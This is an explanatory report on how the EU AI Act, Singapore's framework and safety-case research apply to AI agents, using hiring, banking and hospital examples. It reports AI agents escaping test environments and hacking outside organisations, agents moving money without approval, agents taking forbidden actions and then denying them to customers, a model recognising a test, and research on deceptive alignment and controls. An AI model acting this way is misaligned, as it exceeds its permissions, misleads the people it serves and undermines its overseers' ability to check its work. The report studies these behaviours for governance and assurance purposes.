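| Article | What a high-risk system needs |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout its life, leaving only residual risk that the provider judges acceptable |
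| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data |
| 11 and 12 | Technical documentation and automatic logs |
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers understand its output |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop it |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 43 | A conformity assessment before sale or use |

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, deal mainly with biometric systems and regulated products. They can now apply to assess agentic AI as a separate technology, but the provider of an agent that screens job applicants would not have to use one.

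### The dates now in force

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many guides still give the old start date of August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which sets most of the start dates.

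| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual images of children and of people who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
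| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

An employer that uses an agent to rank candidates therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act today. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Vendors update agents often, so the exemption may be short, but the Act does not specify how much change is significant.

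### An office agent and 300 job applications

Suppose the Annex III rules are in force and a company buys an office agent that the vendor sells for general use. A manager tells it to deal with 300 applications for a sales job. The agent reads the CVs, ranks the candidates and drafts invitations for the top ten.

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never profiling, and scoring people on their skills and experience is profiling. The company can't avoid the high-risk category by having the manager approve the list, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Dividing the work among several agents would not help either, because the guidelines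 treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

It is harder to say whether anyone intended the agent for hiring. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages such uses. Under the draft, the outcome therefore depends on both the vendor's materials and what the manager said. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

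| Vendor's materials | Manager's instruction | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office work | Either of those below | The vendor, with the employer as deployer |
| Hiring consistently excluded | "Rank these candidates" | The employer, because it changed the purpose (Article 25(1)(c)) |
| Hiring consistently excluded | "Deal with these applications" | Unclear, because the agent chose to rank them |

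A vendor that allows every use would have to meet the high-risk requirements for uses as different as marking exams and assessing asylum claims. Most vendors will probably exclude high-risk uses, which moves the duties to their customers.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Schnurr also warns against setting the threshold for becoming a provider too low. If staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves, a strict reading could make thousands of employers providers of high-risk systems. In the earlier example, though, the employer gave job applications to software that could rank people, and relied on the result. Exempting that employer because its instruction was vague would encourage managers to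 give vague instructions.

An employer that becomes the provider may be unable to do what the law requires. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must normally give a new provider its technical documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. But the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the employer responsible therefore also removes its right to the information it needs. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with component suppliers, but does not explain how that requirement fits with this exemption. The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until the Commission settles the matter, the employer's safest course is to block the agent from ranking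 candidates.

Who counts as the provider also affects who supervises the system. The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose maker also built the underlying model. If the employer becomes the provider, a national authority supervises the system instead.

### Oversight, new tools and new models

If the vendor is the provider, it must design the agent so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The employer, as deployer, must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is using the system. A rejected candidate may be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision (Article 86).

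These duties do not guarantee that oversight works. A manager who sees only the top ten candidates can override any of those choices, but can't notice an excellent candidate ranked fortieth. The studies of human reviewers suggest that training alone would not solve this.

A later change to the agent may require a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the agent was assessed. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider.

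A tool that only books interviews would probably not qualify as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, treats purely logistical functions as either outside the high-risk category or eligible for an exemption. A tool that scores video interviews is a more serious case. Schnurr describes a retailer that adds video analysis to its hiring system, feeds it staff records and starts using it for promotions. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them.

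Replacing the language model is a harder case. Schnurr says the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the update, which gives providers a reason to list as many future changes as they can. For the insulin-dosing device UpDoc, the FDA reviewed the list of permitted changes and the tests for each one, but the provider of a hiring agent would approve its own list. If nobody assessed the agent for hiring, there is no baseline for judging the change.

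### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Candidates already have some protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers fixed formulas as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

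For years companies could argue that Article 22 did not apply if a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but would not disclose how it had weighed the data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

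Under the ruling, if the manager invites the top ten of the 300 applicants without opening the other 290 applications, the agent's ranking has probably decided the outcome, even though a person sent the invitations. A manager who reads many of the rejected applications and sometimes moves one onto the shortlist has a better case that a person made the decision. The court set no numerical test for how much reliance is too much.

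The court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender could not have explained the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have counted as making a decision. The amended Article 25(2) of the AI Act creates a similar gap, because the employer has the duties but not the vendor's information.

Article 22 is still a weak substitute for the high-risk rules. It does not require anyone to test a system's accuracy before using it, and a rejected candidate may never learn that an agent gave them a low ranking.

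### How well the Act fits agents

Scholars mostly agree that the Act applies to agents. They disagree about whether its duties make sense for them.

The best argument for the Act is that it regulates uses, so it doesn't go out of date when developers change their designs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that the threshold question for a provider is what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. A bad ranking harms a job candidate equally whether it comes from an office agent or a specialised hiring program, and Annex III covers both.

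The most capable general-purpose models are also subject to separate rules. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply, including by testing models with tools and over sequences of actions. Providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These tests could show that a model is dangerous before anyone builds an agent on it, but they would provide little evidence of whether the agent ranks job candidates fairly.

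*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the most thorough case against the Act. It argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is distinct. An agent can break all three. A model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company connects the model to particular tools, and that company knows much less about the model than the developer does.

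They also criticise Article 15's requirement for accuracy, which presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so several decisions may be defensible. Even where success is easy to measure, an average can hide poor performance on some tasks. When Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, the agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A deployer could not work out from a single accuracy score which of these tasks to withhold from the agent.

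A company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses when a company builds an agent from an open model and connects it to a live database. The harder problem is harm that comes from a combination of systems. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital's program for scoring surgical risk gets an update that its change plan allows. The update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but a separate alarm on the wards uses the score to set its thresholds and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

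The critics' argument is the more important one for agents, because a duty does little good if the company that bears it lacks the information to perform it. The EU could fix part of the problem without a new law for agents. It could require a vendor that wants to exclude hiring as a use to either build that restriction into the product or share its documents with customers who use the product for hiring anyway.

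### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The EU AI Office's first inquiries concern AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that left test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Office asked after finding that the documents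 the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have a plausible defence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

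The Act's text gives some support to both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents affected real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which fits a deliberate choice better than an accident. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies can reply that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. Much may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the market at the time of the test.

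If the exemption applies, a developer would be accountable under the Act for an agent that harms outsiders after release, but not for one that harms them during a test. Developers sometimes test models with fewer safeguards than the released versions have, so outsiders would lack the Act's protection when the risk to them might be greatest.

### Singapore's limits on what agents can do

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and asks organisations to do four things:

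- Assess the risks before deployment and limit them by restricting the agent's tools, data and freedom to act.
- Make named people accountable, and require human approval for significant actions, especially irreversible ones.
- Test the agent on whole tasks, introduce it gradually and monitor it in use.
- Tell users what the agent can do, and train those who work with it.

The company would first consider whether hiring is a suitable task for an agent. If it went ahead, it could let the agent read the 300 applications but not contact candidates or change their records. It would give the agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, so that the logs showed who had authorised each action. It would also need a way to shut the agent down.

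These limits work even if nobody foresaw that the agent would rank people. An agent that can't send messages can't reject anyone by itself, however it interprets "deal with these applications". This is an advantage over the EU's approach, which requires someone to have identified the agent's purpose. But limiting permissions doesn't stop a manager from following the agent's ranking. Annex III covers that case because it applies to systems that evaluate candidates, whether or not they can act on the result.

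The Singaporean framework leaves each organisation to set the difficult thresholds, including which actions are serious enough to need approval. No regulator checks whether a company follows it, and it gives rejected job candidates no new rights, although existing laws still apply. Its main practical advantage is that companies can use it now, whereas the EU's high-risk rules, adopted in 2024, will not apply to hiring until December 2027.

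### Meeting requirements and arguing for safety

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets each requirement on a list, whereas a safety case has to justify a conclusion about the whole system. The two overlap, since Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. But the Act doesn't require a single argument connecting this judgement to the logs, accuracy tests and human oversight.

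A hiring agent could therefore meet each requirement and still treat candidates badly. Its provider could declare an accuracy figure, keep complete logs and give the manager a button to override any result. None of this would show whether the agent had wrongly excluded people whose applications the manager never opened. A safety case with the claim "the agent rarely excludes a candidate who should be on the shortlist" would need evidence from the rejected applications. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that at most 5 per cent of the rejections were wrong would take a random sample of about 60 of them, all found to be correct.

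A provider that follows the EU's technical standards would have even less need to make such an argument. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. That saves work and makes providers easier to compare, but a standard can cover only the hazards its writers thought of. In May 2026 only three of the planned standards were available as public drafts, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The 2026 amendments make clear that the code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't create this presumption.

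A safety case can't replace a conformity assessment. A provider must keep the required logs even if it has shown that the agent is safe without them. A fixed list of requirements also guards against a persuasive safety case that omits something basic, such as a way to stop the agent.

A provider could organise its technical documentation as a safety case and use the Act's requirements to check for omissions. Article 11 already requires the documentation to show that the system complies with those requirements, so much of the same evidence would support the safety case. For hiring systems, however, the provider would still assess its own safety case. Outside review would happen only if the EU extended the role of notified bodies or employers insisted on an independent assessment before buying.

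## Assurance proposals for language-model agents

A company arguing that its agent is safe must first define what the argument covers. Besides the language model, an agent includes its instructions, tools, stored notes, permissions and any other agents it works with, and a change to any of these can alter what it does.

### One model in five different agents

Huyut (2026), a researcher at a Turkish bank, measured this effect in *The Harness Is the Model*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information it receives, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. In a simulated retail bank, four models handled the same 156 customer cases under rules paraphrased from EU law. In the basic harness, the model called one tool at a time and had the bank's whole manual in its instructions. Other versions made the model search for the relevant rule, added eighty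 harmless entries of customer history, had a second copy of the model review every action, or supplied a complete case file and asked for a single decision.

One of the four models handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with the reviewer but only 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the rules, and it fell from best to worst. Another model's results varied by less than two percentage points. Across all four models, the harmless history raised the rate of rule violations from 9.6 to 11.1 per cent.

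The effect can be small. Huyut's test of whether harnesses affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance, and an earlier study that Huyut cites found the harness explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in measured safety. Huyut also tested moderate-sized models with their reasoning mode off. But nobody can tell in advance which models are sensitive to the harness, so a bank has to test the combination of model and harness it will use.

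Assurance also has to check what the agent did, not just what it told the customer. In 26 per cent of the violations, the agent took a forbidden action and then sent a message denying it, so a reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

An agent's permissions also affect how risky it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that can only read data in a test environment with the same product when it has live credentials. It recommends that institutions approve each deployment separately and record its model version, harness, tools, credentials, environment and responsible owner. If several agents work together, institutions should also record which agents may delegate what.

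American bank supervisors do not currently offer a standard for assuring language-model agents. When they revised their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI.

### How errors build up over many steps

An agent may need twenty steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *s*ⁿ. For twenty steps, that chance is 82 per cent when each step is 99 per cent reliable, and 98 per cent when each is 99.9 per cent reliable.

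Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. If failures cluster in the same tasks, more tasks finish without an error than independence would predict. Suppose that one request in 100 is in a language the agent can't read, so every step fails, while all other requests go perfectly. The success rate is then 99 per cent both for the average step and for whole tasks. A developer therefore has to count completed tasks instead of calculating them from the average success rate per step.

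Checks and retries can raise an agent's success rate considerably. If a checker catches 80 per cent of wrong steps and the agent retries them with its usual 99 per cent chance of success, about 0.2 per cent of steps remain wrong, and the success rate over twenty steps rises from 82 to 96 per cent. If the agent repeats its original mistake in half of the retries, the rate rises only to 89 per cent. A checker that shared all the agent's blind spots would catch none of its errors, and the rate would stay at 82 per cent.

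Huyut's reviewer, a second copy of the model, reduced violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent without causing more wrongful refusals. Correct handling of disputed payments, which had a 13-month time limit, rose from 68.8 to 87.5 per cent. But correct handling of requests to withdraw from a loan within 14 days stayed at 66.7 per cent, plausibly because the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates as the agent. A few lines of ordinary code can count days reliably, so developers should use that instead of either copy of the model.

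Retries also risk repeating a step that has already taken effect, such as a payment whose confirmation got lost.

### The same task eight times

A regulated firm needs an agent that applies a rule correctly every time, and a single test run cannot establish that. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, running each task eight times. The tasks included reconciling accounts, calculating loan payoffs and paying suppliers. Half of them also involved a simulated colleague who answered questions, approved requests and changed instructions.

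| Model | Working alone: attempts fully correct | Working alone: tasks correct all eight times | With a colleague: attempts fully correct | With a colleague: tasks correct all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |

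Working alone, Sol completed 32 per cent of the tasks eight times in a row. If it had had a 55 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have done so on less than 1 per cent of them. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which suggests that a bank could improve reliability by giving an agent only the work it does well. But eight successes are not enough to identify that work, because by the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent.

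An agent can also be consistently wrong. In one task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. They deducted the fees from the customer's refund and then collected them again as a separate charge.

The most serious failures for a regulator concern approval. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the agent needed permission before moving money. The agent went ahead with the transaction in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them. It acted without approval in 31 of these and moved a different amount from the one approved in the other ten. Grok never broke the rule. A payment tool that rejected any transfer without a matching approval would have stopped all 41, regardless of the model's reasoning.

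The benchmark's grading is strict. An attempt could fail because the agent overwrote a colleague's note, so the failure rates probably overstate how often customers would be harmed. GPT-6.1 Sol was both one of the models tested and the main grader, although Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with about 98 per cent of its verdicts on whole tasks.

Other studies find the same inconsistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, including airline customer service tasks. They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Every model had low consistency scores, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years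 while accuracy rose much faster, but newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better.

In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three older models each attempted 200 customer-service tasks 50 times and had mixed results on 94 to 123 of them, depending on the model. The researchers had screened the tasks beforehand, so these counts do not apply to customer service in general. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that language models asked ten times whether a contract complies with a policy can change their verdict, even with random sampling turned off.

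Language-model agents seem to be more consistent in the tools they call than in the values they enter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs of 19 tasks, some of them scheduling. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity score of 0.87, but the score for the values they entered was 0.69. A scheduling agent may therefore reliably call the booking tool but not always enter the same date.

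### What the proposals ask developers to produce

Several groups have proposed ways to use such measurements to argue that an agent is safe. The four proposals below require different things of developers, and none reports a trial on an agent in live use.

| Proposal | What developers would produce | How far its authors tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Component Testing* | Written limits on autonomy, difficult test sequences, live monitoring and records that an auditor can follow | Constructed examples from medicine, industry and transport | Of 262 papers reviewed, only 14 deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time |
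| *AGENTSAFE* | A risk register, 50 to 100 test scenarios, enforceable rules, a safety case, targets for stopping the agent and signed logs | A plan for testing | No test results |
| *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* | Evidence on five aspects of trustworthiness, from what the agent perceives to the final audit | A survey of other people's work | The same gaps in four engineering fields |
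| *Regret Dominates Surprise* | A model of the system's goals, a list of decisions people would regret, and thresholds for calling a human | A simulation and a replay of recorded runs | Large gains in the simulation, mixed results in the replay |

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers collect evidence from whole sequences of an agent's actions. Ordinary software testing assumes that the same input gives the same result and that tests of the parts, with some tests of how they connect, support a claim about the whole. An agent can violate both assumptions. It can also reach the right result by a forbidden route. In CXBench, a customer-service benchmark cited by Huyut, 80.1 per cent of the runs with the right outcome had followed a non-compliant process, so a test that compared only the final account balance would have passed them.

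Mirto and colleagues counted papers on each topic but did not measure how good the methods are, and a single reviewer chose which papers to include. Still, the shortage of work on keeping evidence valid is a practical problem for systems that change after approval, as Waymo's and Doctronic's do.

*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), provides the most concrete list of documents. A developer first records each of the agent's abilities beside the harm it could cause. For a hospital agent that reads patient records, one entry is that it might leak personal details in a summary. That entry leads to a rule that software enforces, a test scenario, and a claim in the safety case. This link from hazard to evidence is valuable because a reviewer can see which hazards have no test.

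The numbers in their proposal are less consistent. One example requires the system to halt unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9 per cent reliability. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 3,000 successful halts, with no failures, to support that figure. A hundred scenarios without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent.

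Khan and colleagues also combine the results into one "Risk Coverage Score", which could let good results on minor risks offset a bad result on a serious one. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting minimum standards, so that one failed safety test blocks approval even if the average is good. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) compare power grids, vehicles and robots, large computing centres, and communication networks. In all four they find too little assurance that agents stay safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal proof together with live monitoring, and inadequate human oversight. They propose a shared framework with graded levels of certification, like those in aviation.

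Such a framework would still need rules for each field. Suppose an agent managing a power grid redirects electricity around a damaged line. The command may be valid and within the agent's permissions but still overload a second line, and then a third. A check on the command alone would miss this, so the monitor needs a physical model of the grid, whereas a bank's monitor needs a record of approvals.

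The most specific mechanism, and the only one of the four with experimental results, decides when an agent should stop and call a human. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, calculate a risk index from the agent's logs:

index = persistence × user sensitivity ÷ remaining trust, up to a maximum of 1.

Persistence grows with each prompt the agent sends. User sensitivity rises when the person answers slowly, refuses or gives up. In one example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds instead of 5 to respond to a medication reminder. After two prompts the index is 0.27, and the agent continues. After five prompts it is about 0.56, close to the threshold of 0.6 at which the agent must reconsider. In the experiments, a human takes over at 0.8.

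Under the new method, none of the 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor ended in the failure it aims to prevent, compared with 96 per cent under a system that relied on the sensor. The test heavily favoured the new method, because the other system had lost its only source of information. The researchers also defined the failure as a loss of trust, calculated from the index itself.

They then applied the method to recorded runs of 208 harmful requests. The share that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or the index blocked rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent. For the five models that had seldom refused, the share changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers set one input based on the known type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, but a live system would have to identify the type of harm itself. Their figures also do not show how many harmless requests the index would block.

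The index has a more basic weakness in medicine. It rises when a person resists, so an agent that gave a patient the wrong appointment and received a quick "thanks" would score as low risk. The paper's better idea is to have engineers set the escalation thresholds before release, where a reviewer can examine them, instead of letting the agent decide when to escalate.

### Safety cases for a model and for its use

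Researchers have developed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, largely separately from work on particular deployments. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out an early framework in which a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues rated example arguments on whether a developer could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three criteria, and they concluded that strong arguments for very powerful systems would probably need further research.

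Feakins (2026) says in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now appear in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas. In 2025 other researchers applied Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters to frontier models. Feakins argues that AI alignment specialists have made too little use of established safety engineering, and reworks their sketches into a safety case covering two dangers. One is that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

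A safety case of this kind concerns what a model could do regardless of who uses it, so it would not show that a hospital's agent books the right appointment. But a hospital that tested only its booking system might know nothing about how the underlying model responds to hidden instructions.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) joins the two in an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced argument covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the social and technical parts, so a reviewer can trace a claim about patients to evidence about software. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, in which a system is assessed in its setting and greater risk requires more evidence.

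The argument starts from the whole system in use and works down to the model. York's SACE method covers the system and its surroundings, and AMLAS covers a component trained for one purpose. A general-purpose model also needs an argument about dangerous behaviour that may emerge from its wider abilities. For a hospital's agent, the model's developer might show how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a message. The hospital would then have to show that its agent could do little harm when the model obeyed them.

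This division is sensible because each organisation makes the safety argument for what it controls, but it depends on the developer sharing its evidence, which the EU's AI Act does not always require. Habli and colleagues' examples help to explain the argument but cannot show that using it prevents accidents.

### A short safety case for an appointment agent

A hypothetical agent reschedules hospital outpatient appointments when patients ask by text message. It reads the message, finds a free slot, offers it and makes the change.

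The top claim is that *the agent is acceptably safe for rescheduling routine outpatient appointments at one hospital, at the request of adult patients*. The claim applies to one version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the booking system. It excludes cancer referrals, pregnancy care and any appointment for which a clinician has not entered a latest safe date. Three hazards are enough to show the structure, though a real hazard log would list more.

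| | Care comes too late | A patient loses their place | The agent misses a worrying symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No appointment moves past its latest safe date | Every patient keeps a valid appointment and knows when it is | At least 99 per cent of messages about worrying symptoms reach a nurse |
| Limit on powers | The booking tool compares the dates and rejects late slots | The tool books the new slot and releases the old one in a single operation; the agent cannot cancel | The agent gives no medical advice; listed words send the message to a nurse automatically |
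| Test | Try slots just before, on and after each limit | Interrupt the operation at every point | 300 different past messages that mention such symptoms, with no misses |
| Live monitoring | Daily search for appointments past their date | Hourly comparison of confirmations with bookings | Nurses read a random sample of messages that the agent handled alone |

The first two columns depend little on the language model. If the model chooses a slot that is too late, the booking tool rejects it. The tool also writes the confirmation from the booking record, so the agent can't report a change that never happened. An agent that completed only 82 per cent of its tasks would annoy patients, but it would not endanger them if every failure left the old appointment in place and sent the request to staff.

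The third claim is the weakest. A patient might write, "Can't face the bus on Tuesday, legs have swollen up again." The agent could move the appointment correctly but miss a sign of heart failure. No date limit would prevent this, and a list of words will not cover every way of describing an illness.

Suppose the hospital receives 40,000 requests a year and 200 of them mention a worrying symptom. If the agent misses 1 per cent of these, it misses two patients a year. Nurses who read 100 of the agent's messages a week would expect to find one of the missed cases about every four years. Even if the agent missed 10 per cent, they would find only two or three a year. The sample is therefore too small to show promptly that the claim has failed.

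Running each of the 300 test messages ten times would reveal inconsistency, but it would still cover only 300 ways of describing illness. A test also cannot fully represent real use if the model recognises it as a test, as when an agent in Rupawalla's development runs called an email "likely planted".

A better safeguard would be to ask every patient a fixed question about whether their symptoms have changed, and have ordinary software refer anyone who answers yes to a nurse. The hospital could also check whether patients whose appointments were postponed came in as emergencies. The question would still miss patients who answered no by mistake.

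Hsu and colleagues suggest that approval should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it. For this agent, the hospital would return to having staff approve every change if any of these happened:

- Anyone changed the model, its instructions, its tools or the booking system, until the relevant tests had passed again.
- An appointment moved past its latest safe date, or a patient lost their place.
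- The agent missed a symptom and the patient came to serious harm, or nurses found more than one miss in a month.
- The monitoring stopped working for more than a day.
- Six months passed without a new review.

The first condition works only if the hospital controls when the supplier updates the model. If many of the hospital's agents run on a shared platform, a fault in the platform should also suspend them all. Hsu and colleagues propose this rule for banks, though their scheme is still a working draft.

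### Whether it is too early

Some of the evidence suggests that safety cases for language-model agents are premature. Clymer and colleagues found no fully satisfactory argument for advanced models. Rupawalla concludes from Bank-World that agents should not yet handle financial work unsupervised. The assurance proposals have almost no record in live use, so a hospital that adopted one would be testing the method as well as the agent. A polished safety case might also persuade managers to remove human checks they would otherwise have kept.

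A narrow safety claim needs much less evidence than a general one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. The appointment agent needs only a constrained claim. Its booking tool cannot prescribe drugs or send money, so nobody has to show that the model understands medicine or would refuse to help a criminal. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that organisations should demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy.

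Narrow scope restricts what an agent can do, but people can still write anything to it. Patients will send jokes, questions about medicines and messages meant for someone else, and an attacker may send instructions. The constraints can also loosen over time. A hospital pleased with the agent may let it handle cancer referrals without collecting new evidence.

On balance, the reply is convincing for hazards that ordinary software can block. For other hazards, the critics are right that the evidence is thin, and a human should keep making the decision until it improves. The appointment agent's safety case is feasible mainly because the booking tool enforces a latest date for each appointment. If the hospital asked the agent to judge which patients could safely wait, the tool would have no such date to enforce, and the whole case would depend on how accurately the model assessed each patient's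 illness.
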